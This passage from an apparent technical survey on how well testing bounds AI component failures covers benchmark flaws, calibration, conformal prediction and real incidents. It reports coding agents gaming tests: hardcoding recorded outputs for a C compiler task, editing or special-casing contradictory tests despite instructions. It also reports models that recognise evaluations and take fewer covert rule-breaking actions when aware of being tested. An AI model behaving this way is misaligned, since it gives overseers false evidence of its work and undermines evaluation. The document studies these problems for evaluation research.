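Letting the model reason step by step before answering barely helped. Under the most harmful word-level changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop from 2.8 points to 2.4. Combining changes did more harm. On one benchmark, some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by about 45%.

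Some of the reported sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They found that rigid scoring rules often marked correct answers as wrong because the model had used a synonym or different phrasing. They concluded that modern models are more robust than earlier studies had suggested. Claude's small loss on paraphrases fits this conclusion, but GPT-5's larger loss does not, though GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning. Typos differ from template changes, and every model in the table lost more than six points to word-level changes. Real users make typos, so there is a distribution shift between a test suite of clean questions and real use.

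A component may also pass a test partly because it is familiar with the original wording of the questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers lost accuracy on paraphrased questions. Models were slightly more stable on newer benchmarks, which would make sense if they had seen the older questions during training, but the correlation was weak.

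### Many programs pass the same tests

Suppose a component must answer yes or no to each of 30 possible inputs. There are about a billion (2³⁰) ways to do this. If the component passes tests on ten of the inputs, about a million (2²⁰) of those ways are still possible, and only one of them is right on the other 20 inputs. Sion and April likewise point out that far more programs pass a test suite than meet the specification.

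Training doesn't choose blindly among the candidates, which is why machine learning works at all, but the choice depends partly on accidents. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same data by the same method, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of the network. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary tests but differed on tests of conditions that matter in use, such as medical images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The researchers called this *underspecification*, because the data and the test score don't determine how the model behaves elsewhere. Developers who pick the copy with the best score are choosing almost at random among those behaviours.

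SpecBench contains similar evidence from 2026, although it compares programs written by different AI agents rather than copies of one model. The agents had to build complete systems, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, and could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues then ran hidden tests on the programs. Nearly all the programs passed almost all the visible tests, whichever model had written them, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. A developer who saw only the visible results would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

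One of the programs, an SQL database, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The visible tests checked one database command at a time, and the agent had written a separate piece of code for each command. A hidden test might join two tables, group the result by a column from the second table, and filter the groups. The program's grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had added. The specification already required the program to handle such combinations.

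### When the tests become the target

An agent that can see its tests can keep changing its program until they pass. The *evaluation gap* measures how much this inflates the result. It is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests derived from the same specification. SpecBench's 30 tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden tests each.

The gap grew with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

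In one case, the agent had to write a C compiler. It first ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and recorded their output. It then submitted 2,900 lines of code that recognised each test program and printed the recorded output. This code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The automatic search around the agent kept whichever program scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

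Littlewood and Wright's warning about repeated attempts at the same test applies to this search too. If a faulty program has a 1% chance of passing a suite, an agent that tries 300 such programs has a 95% chance of finding one that passes, assuming the attempts are independent. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to that program, because the agent selected it for passing. In a related experiment, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. After ten rounds, 26% of the tasks showed a gain on the visible measure but no gain in realistic use. After 100 rounds, 58% of the tasks did.

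Deliberate cheating was rare, although Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". An honest programmer who can handle simple cases may still fail on combinations of them because they are harder. The results of adding visible tests of combinations point to both reward hacking and difficulty as causes. On the SQL task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do the work but had lacked a reason to. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks.

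Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating separately from lack of skill. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the specification, to stop if the tests were wrong, and not to modify the tests. An agent that follows these instructions can't pass, so every pass means the agent violated them. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems.

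Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote programs that recognised the altered test and returned the answer needed to pass it. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the equivalent SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but worsened results on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the agent stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. These models are all from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones.

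The gap doesn't always appear. In October 2026, Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services, five times each, from precise specifications. All 15 programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. These services were much smaller than SpecBench's larger tasks, and the model was newer than those in the other two studies, so the result may not hold for large projects.

### Components that recognise a test

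A component that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well only during the test. Even software without artificial intelligence can do this. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full emission controls only during those tests. The cars would have passed further laboratory tests of the same kind.

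Language models can recognise some tests because the tests were in their training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a widely used set of 500 SWE-bench problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI probed its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number.

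In another task, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it. Its written reasoning also included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior". The model had inferred that it was being tested and used outside knowledge to pass. A bug in a company's private code has no public release notes for the model to recall, so passing this way is no evidence that the model could fix such a bug.

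Models can also recognise tests they have never seen. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

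Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes behaviour, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that it does. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of being evaluated, and more when they were less aware. Neither study covers models released in 2026 or gives a factor for correcting test results. If behaviour depends on whether a case looks like a test, which almost all test cases do and few real ones do, passes bound the failure rate only for cases that the component takes to be tests.

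### When the oracle is wrong

Even a perfect sample of cases is useless if the oracle can't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. If the oracle accepts a fraction a of wrong outputs, the tests bound only the rate of failures it would catch, and the bound on the rate of all failures becomes 3/(n(1 − a)). An oracle that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. If it misses every failure of one kind, passing the tests provides no evidence about whether the component fails in that way.

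OpenAI's audits show how difficult it is to write reliable tests. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function by a name that the problem statement never mentioned, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the statement had left out. The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the full set, and the share could be higher because this audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

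OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Within months, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an independent audit of the whole benchmark found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

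Most of these flaws make a model look worse than it is, because the tests reject correct work. For someone relying on passes, tests that accept incorrect work matter more. Low-coverage tests can let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found that such tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the pipeline's figure was 4.1%.

The scores suggest that some passes were unearned. The best result on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the higher score amounts to 587 of the 731 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound by the pipeline's count, and 482 by the engineers'. Even a model that solved every sound task must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or 105 by the stricter count. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and in others the model may have guessed well or remembered the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly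 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

Benchmarks outside coding also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and discarded 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set. Their confidence scores also looked better, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent appear overconfident.

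### What deliberate search adds

Testers can also look for failures directly, by trying unusual combinations, attacking the component as a hostile user would, or reading its code for weak points. Organisations often call this red-teaming when they test an AI model. Dong and colleagues distinguish *debug testing*, which aims to find as many failures as possible, from *assessment testing*, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. Debug testing can cover kinds of cases that haven't yet appeared in recorded traffic.

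The result of a search depends heavily on who searches and what they already believe. Sion and April tested this with the three services described above. The agent's own programs were all correct, so they used 46 variants of reference programs, each with one deliberate, or *seeded*, fault that the small visible test suite missed. They compared the tests the building agent had written for itself with those of a verifier, a second copy of the same model that was given the specification but none of the builder's conversation. The verifier wrote one set of tests from the specification alone and another after reading the program.

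The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the seeded faults, averaged over five runs, and the verifier's detected 95.4%. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's on one, and they tied on the other 34. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

A payment request carries a key so that repeating the request doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification tied this key to the user, but one seeded fault tied it to the login session, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. A programmer can easily forget to test a subtle rule even after understanding it. The builder had implemented this rule correctly, but it wrote no test that would catch the fault in any of its five runs, so its tests would still have passed if a later change had introduced the fault.

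A verifier based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than the builder's model, detected 85.1% of the faults, the same share as the builder's own tests. It found no fault that the same-model verifier missed, and missed 13 that the same-model verifier found, even though unrelated models might be expected to share fewer blind spots. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester, so the result is weak evidence about whether using different models helps. The study also covers only seeded faults in three small programs, and in one of them the builder and the same-model verifier found exactly the same faults.

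Independent checking can also block correct programs. Only 0.7% of the tests in the same-model verifier's full set required behaviour that the reference program didn't have. But if the developers had released only programs that passed every test, the verifier would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct ones. This count excludes failures caused by a larger problem. The researchers' own test software ran certain tests without their inputs, so those tests failed on every program. The researchers found the mistake only after the campaign, though the building agent had objected to some of the failures during it.

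Suppose now that a red team searches for a month and finds nothing. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the component has a serious fault, and d the probability that the search would find such a fault if it existed. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fault remains is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π]

If π is 50% and the search catches 95% of faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault to about 5%. If the search catches only 20%, the probability is still 44%. Seeding known faults is one way to estimate d, but the estimate applies to real faults only if they are about as hard to find. Difficulty made a large difference in Zhong and colleagues' study, where language models that reviewed the agents' work caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

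Even with a reliable value of d, the formula gives only the probability that a fault exists, and the operator also needs to know how often it will cause a failure. An undiscovered fault might affect every tenth customer or only a single customer in ten years. Importance sampling can convert the results of a targeted search into a failure rate because the tester knows how likely each case was to be drawn, both in the search and in real use. Nobody knows the probability that a red-teamer would think of a particular prompt, so red-teaming results can't be weighted this way. Ten thousand failed attacks therefore can't be counted as n in the 3/n bound, and a more skilled or patient attacker may try something those attacks didn't cover.

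## Can a confidence score show which outputs are wrong?

Test results show how a component performed overall, but an operator approving an agent's payment needs to know whether that particular payment is correct. A confidence score seems to provide this information. If the failures that testing missed had low scores, the operator could block the low-scoring actions and allow the rest.

### Where the number comes from

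A classifier usually computes a raw score f_k for each class k and turns these scores into numbers that add up to one. The standard conversion is the softmax function, which gives class k the value e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r), where the sum runs over all classes r. The results look like probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that they match how often each class is correct.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. An answer's probability applies to its exact wording, so a correct answer can get a low probability if it can be phrased in many ways. Developers therefore also score confidence in other ways. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) lists several that need no extra training, such as asking the model to state a probability or evaluate its own answer. Developers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers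 agree, or have a second model judge the output.

Agreement among repeated answers measures how consistent a model is, not how often it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The more samples the developer takes, the more likely it is that the wrong answer will be the most common one. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, calls this a "stable hallucination".

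### What calibration leaves out

Let c be the confidence score, and let Y be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99, about 100 of them will be wrong, and the identical scores can't show which.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a component that always reports its own average success rate is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives every output the same score. To be useful, a score must also rank right outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

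The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Testers sort outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. An error of zero can still hide a badly calibrated group, as in this invented example of an agent that processes payments:

| Payments | Number | Confidence score | Processed correctly | Actual success rate |
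|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 9,000 | 90% | 8,550 | 95% |
| Foreign | 1,000 | 90% | 450 | 45% |
| All | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 90% |

The calibration error over all payments is zero, yet the component gets more than half of the foreign payments wrong. A tester who checks the foreign payments separately will find the problem, but there are countless ways to split the payments, and the tester can't tell from the overall figure which one to try.

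### Confidence far from the training data

A component can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens with a common type of neural network. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier built from ReLUs and the usual linear layers divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

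If we multiply all of an input's numbers by a growing factor, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate, and in almost every direction one class's lead over all the others grows without limit. The softmax function converts a larger lead into higher confidence. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives 73%, 5 gives 99.3%, and 10 gives 99.995%.

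So for almost any input x and any confidence level below 100%, there is a factor α such that the network's confidence on αx is at least that high. The theorem requires that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary images. It also doesn't cover current language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

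Where the theorem applies, rejecting low-confidence outputs can't catch these inputs, because the network's confidence on them is high. Temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all class scores by a constant, doesn't help either, because the top class's lead still grows without limit after the division. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which base their scores on distance from stored examples, give every class almost equal confidence far from the training data. For images, they trained ReLU networks to have low confidence on random noise and on the most misleading variations of it. This also lowered the networks' confidence on many unrelated images, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

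### Measurements on language models and agents

Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on a range of reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. Lowering all the scores to correct for the average overconfidence would therefore make the scores on easy tests less accurate.

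For an agent, a confidence score estimates whether a long series of actions will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 randomly chosen software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each model also estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. It made one estimate before the work started, with access to the task and the existing code, and another after reviewing the finished patch. It could not run the tests.

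| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after review | AUROC before work | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates of success made after review were little better than guessing at ranking successes above failures. Estimates made before the work were slightly better for all three models, but the differences were not statistically significant. In one task, the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The first estimate took this risk into account and put the chance of success at 45%. The estimate rose to 82% after review of a plausible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

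Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI judged broken. If the tests in every broken task rejected a correct patch, the actual success rates could be as high as about 65%, 52% and 57%. The gap between confidence and success would then almost disappear for Claude and shrink greatly for GPT, but remain large for Gemini. Wrong test verdicts also make a confidence score look worse at ranking outputs than it is.

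When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate, GPT's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores using a simple curve fitted to known outcomes, reduced the error to 0.01. But such a curve normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Almost every patch would then get a score fairly close to 35%. The operator would have an accurate figure for how often the agent succeeds, but still little idea which patches were wrong. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs first lowered the scores of failing patches more than those of good ones, but these differences could also be due to chance.

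Other studies report partly better results. The three prompting methods in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also produced overconfident scores, but the scores were useful for ranking. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that overconfidence depends on the kind of tool an agent uses, and that web search and similar sources of evidence systematically increase it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed scores from features of an agent's whole run instead of asking for a probability at the end. A simple model fitted to these features beat existing methods at both calibration and ranking on eight benchmarks. Fitting such a model requires runs whose outcomes are already known, so it depends on a reliable oracle.

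### Refusing below a threshold

Operators can set a threshold and let the component act only when its confidence score reaches it. Otherwise the component abstains, and a person or a slower method takes over. The example below assumes perfectly calibrated scores for 10,000 actions, with 6,000 scored at 99%, 3,000 at 90% and 1,000 at 60%.

| Rule | Actions taken | Errors among them | Actions refused | Refused actions that would have been right |
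|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 10,000 | 760 | 0 | 0 |
| Act at 90% or above | 9,000 | 360 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Act at 99% or above | 6,000 | 60 | 4,000 | 3,300 |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% prevents 300 errors but sends another 3,000 actions to a person, and 2,700 of those actions were correct. Even the strictest threshold leaves 60 errors, all with the highest score.

The best threshold depends on what errors and refusals cost. If an error costs L and a refusal costs R, acting on an output with confidence score c costs (1 − c)L on average, so the component should act when c is above 1 − R/L. If a wrong payment costs £1,000 and a manual check costs £5, the threshold is 99.5%. This only works if the scores are accurate at that level. By the calculation for passed tests, 598 payments above the threshold would have to be correct in a row to show with 95% confidence that such payments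 fail no more than once in 200.

Kaddour and colleagues found that 72% of the confidence scores from an ordinary review of failing patches were 0.7 or higher, so a rule that accepted patches scoring 0.7 or higher would have let most of the bad ones through. The share fell to 45% when the reviewer had to look for bugs first.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use any confidence score, however poor, to produce a set of possible answers with a mathematical guarantee of how often the set contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Suppose a classifier sorts customer emails into types, and its operator wants the set to contain the right type at least 90% of the time, so the permitted miss rate α is 10%.

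1. The operator collects n new emails that played no part in training and has someone label them correctly. Here n is 99.
2. For each email, the operator calculates how badly the classifier did. A common choice is one minus the softmax value of the right type, so a classifier that gave the right type only 0.3 gets a score of 0.7.
3. The operator sorts these calibration scores and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In this case it is the 90th smallest of the 99. Suppose its value is 0.85.
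4. For each later email, the prediction set contains every type whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every type with a softmax value of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives "refund" 0.70, "complaint" 0.20 and "fraud" 0.10, the set is "refund" and "complaint".

The proof rests on a symmetry. If the new email comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the right type. In general,

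1 − α ≤ Pr(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works. If its scores are pure noise, the guarantee still holds, but the sets become so large that they are useless.

The method needs exchangeable data, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would be just as likely in any other order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If the operator knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become, weighting the calibration scores can correct for the shift, but the operator often has to estimate those weights. The steps of an agent's run are not exchangeable, because each action changes what comes next. Whole runs can be exchangeable if the tasks come from a stable source and the agent stays the same.

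The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration emails, the true coverage an operator gets is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%.

An agent that makes a payment needs one answer rather than a set. The operator could let it act only when the set has a single member, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those cases alone. If half of all sets have one member and every miss falls among them, the guarantee still holds, but 20% of the agent's actions are wrong.

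### Why there is no guarantee for the individual case

The same problem arises for groups of people. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's blood pressure. With 95% coverage, the ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older ones.

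A patient would prefer *conditional coverage*, a 95% chance that the range is right for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If patients' features vary continuously, any method that guarantees it without such assumptions must give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every patient. The sample will almost never include another patient with exactly the same features, so the data can't rule out unusual outcomes for people with exactly those features.

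Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet the weaker requirement of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of patients. A crude method, if δ is 10%, is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage over all patients. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of patients, so even if they all fall within one group of 10%, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. The paper's main theorem shows that, for features that vary continuously, no method that works for every possible distribution can do substantially better. For groups as small as one patient in a thousand, the doctor would need ranges with 99.995% coverage, which would usually be too wide to be useful.

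The theorem applies to a guarantee for every possible group. If the operator names a limited number of groups in advance, such as domestic and foreign payments, and calibrates each one separately, each group gets its own guarantee. Each group then needs enough data. For a permitted miss rate of 1%, a group with fewer than 99 calibration cases gets a set containing every possible answer. Assumptions about the data, such as that similar patients have similar outcomes, can also help, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions being true.

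### A reliability certificate for black-box models

Mouzouni offers the best constructive reply to doubts about confidence scores, a method that needs no access to a model's internals. The tester asks the model each calibration question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by size. The conformal score is the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 if the most common answer is right. A person checks the top answer to each of n questions, where n is 50 or 100, and the *reliability level* is the number of top answers that are right divided by n + 1.

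GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 96.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached only 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. False answers that a model gives repeatedly lower the level because a person has checked the answers. A score based only on agreement would count them as high confidence.

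The level is close to ordinary accuracy and slightly low on average, but a single small batch can still make the model look more accurate than it is. If 47 of 50 answers are right, the level is 92%, while the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 84% to 98%. The level also describes the whole set of questions, so it doesn't show which 8% of the answers are wrong.

Mouzouni also built prediction sets for GPT-4.1 from its ranked answers, with a coverage target of 90%. The sets met the target on GSM8K and TruthfulQA but missed it on the other three benchmarks, with coverage of 83.8% on MMLU, 79.2% on film recommendations and 70.7% on programming problems. Mouzouni explains that the model never produced a right answer on 15% to 27% of the questions in these three benchmarks, so a set made up of its answers couldn't contain one. Strictly, the theorem would then require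 a set of all possible answers, which would be useless to a user. The MMLU figure is uncertain, because the same paper reports average coverage of 97.9% on that benchmark over 100 random splits of the data.

When the sets fall short of their target, a developer can conclude that the model lacks the ability to do the task and that more samples won't help, which is useful to know before deployment. The experiments covered only single questions and answers, so they don't show how well the method works for agents that take many steps.

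### When two checks agree

If one score can't identify the errors, a second opinion might. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If they always miss the same errors, the joint rate is 1%, and the second check adds nothing. When both miss rates are 1% and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the joint rate is

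0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives about 0.11%, eleven times the rate for independent checks.

Two checks can tend to miss the same errors even if neither influences the other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 2% of errors are subtle, and each check independently misses a random half of these but catches all the rest. Each check then misses 1% of all errors. Multiplying the two miss rates suggests that both checks would miss only 0.01% of errors. In fact, both miss a quarter of the subtle errors, or 0.5% of all errors, which is fifty times as many.

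Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07% of them. If the failures had been independent, two given versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected it at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed this.

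For very reliable programs, testing can't show whether different versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together in a given hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. Even if the true probability were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a test lasting 100 years would have a more than 90% chance of showing no joint failure.

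Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the overlap, because two models that both give the right answer would then be counted as sharing a mistake.

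Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and they choose at random among wrong answers, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If instead they are both wrong on 12% of the questions, rather than the 4% expected from independent errors, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Shared errors also distort the results when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too.

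Models can make the same errors for reasons other than shared gaps in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotated order of the options, a marginal pattern remained. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how much models would share errors in other work.

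Forecasts avoid the problem of answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research rather than from the same questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every good forecaster.

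Kaddour and colleagues' experiment shows that agreement between models can be misleading. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work started on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When the models had to look for bugs in the finished patch, they agreed in only 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Both conditions used the same models, so the difference came from the instructions and from what the models could see.

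## Which failures got past testing in deployed systems?

Accident investigators and companies have published detailed accounts of AI components that failed after passing tests or during testing. These accounts show how failures stayed hidden, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. People investigate a system because something went wrong, their reports seldom record how often it worked, and some failures never lead to a report.

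### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's case summary, the road was dry and lit by street lights.

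The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, when she had not yet entered its lane, as Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the way only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, and hard braking takes about 23 metres on a dry road. A car at that speed could therefore have stopped easily after the radar first detected her, but not after the software identified her as moving into its way.

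The NTSB found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Designers who have not considered that people may cross outside a crosswalk are unlikely to test for it.

Driving on public roads can expose cases that nobody thought of, but only if they come up and someone acts on them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's 40 cars in Tempe had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, besides the fatal one, between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions, which give little evidence of how a car responds to someone crossing in the dark. One car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane, and another time the safety driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. The NTSB learned that Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from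 the companies.

Uber's last protection depended on an environment assumption, that the operator would watch the road and brake if the software didn't. The Tempe police concluded that she had been watching a television programme.

Herzberg would have survived if the car had slowed in time for any object that could enter its path, however the software classified the object. A person walking at normal speed covers nearly eight metres in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes, so the car would have had to treat her as a possible obstacle from early on. A proof that a car always does this would assume that the sensors detect the object and that the object moves no faster than some stated speed. The drawback is that the car would also slow for many people who do not intend to step into the road.

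### An update that sent cars past school buses

US school buses carry flashing red lights and a folding stop sign to halt traffic while children get on and off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to stop for these buses and then drive past them too early. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving by July of that year, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but earlier versions of the software had driven those miles.

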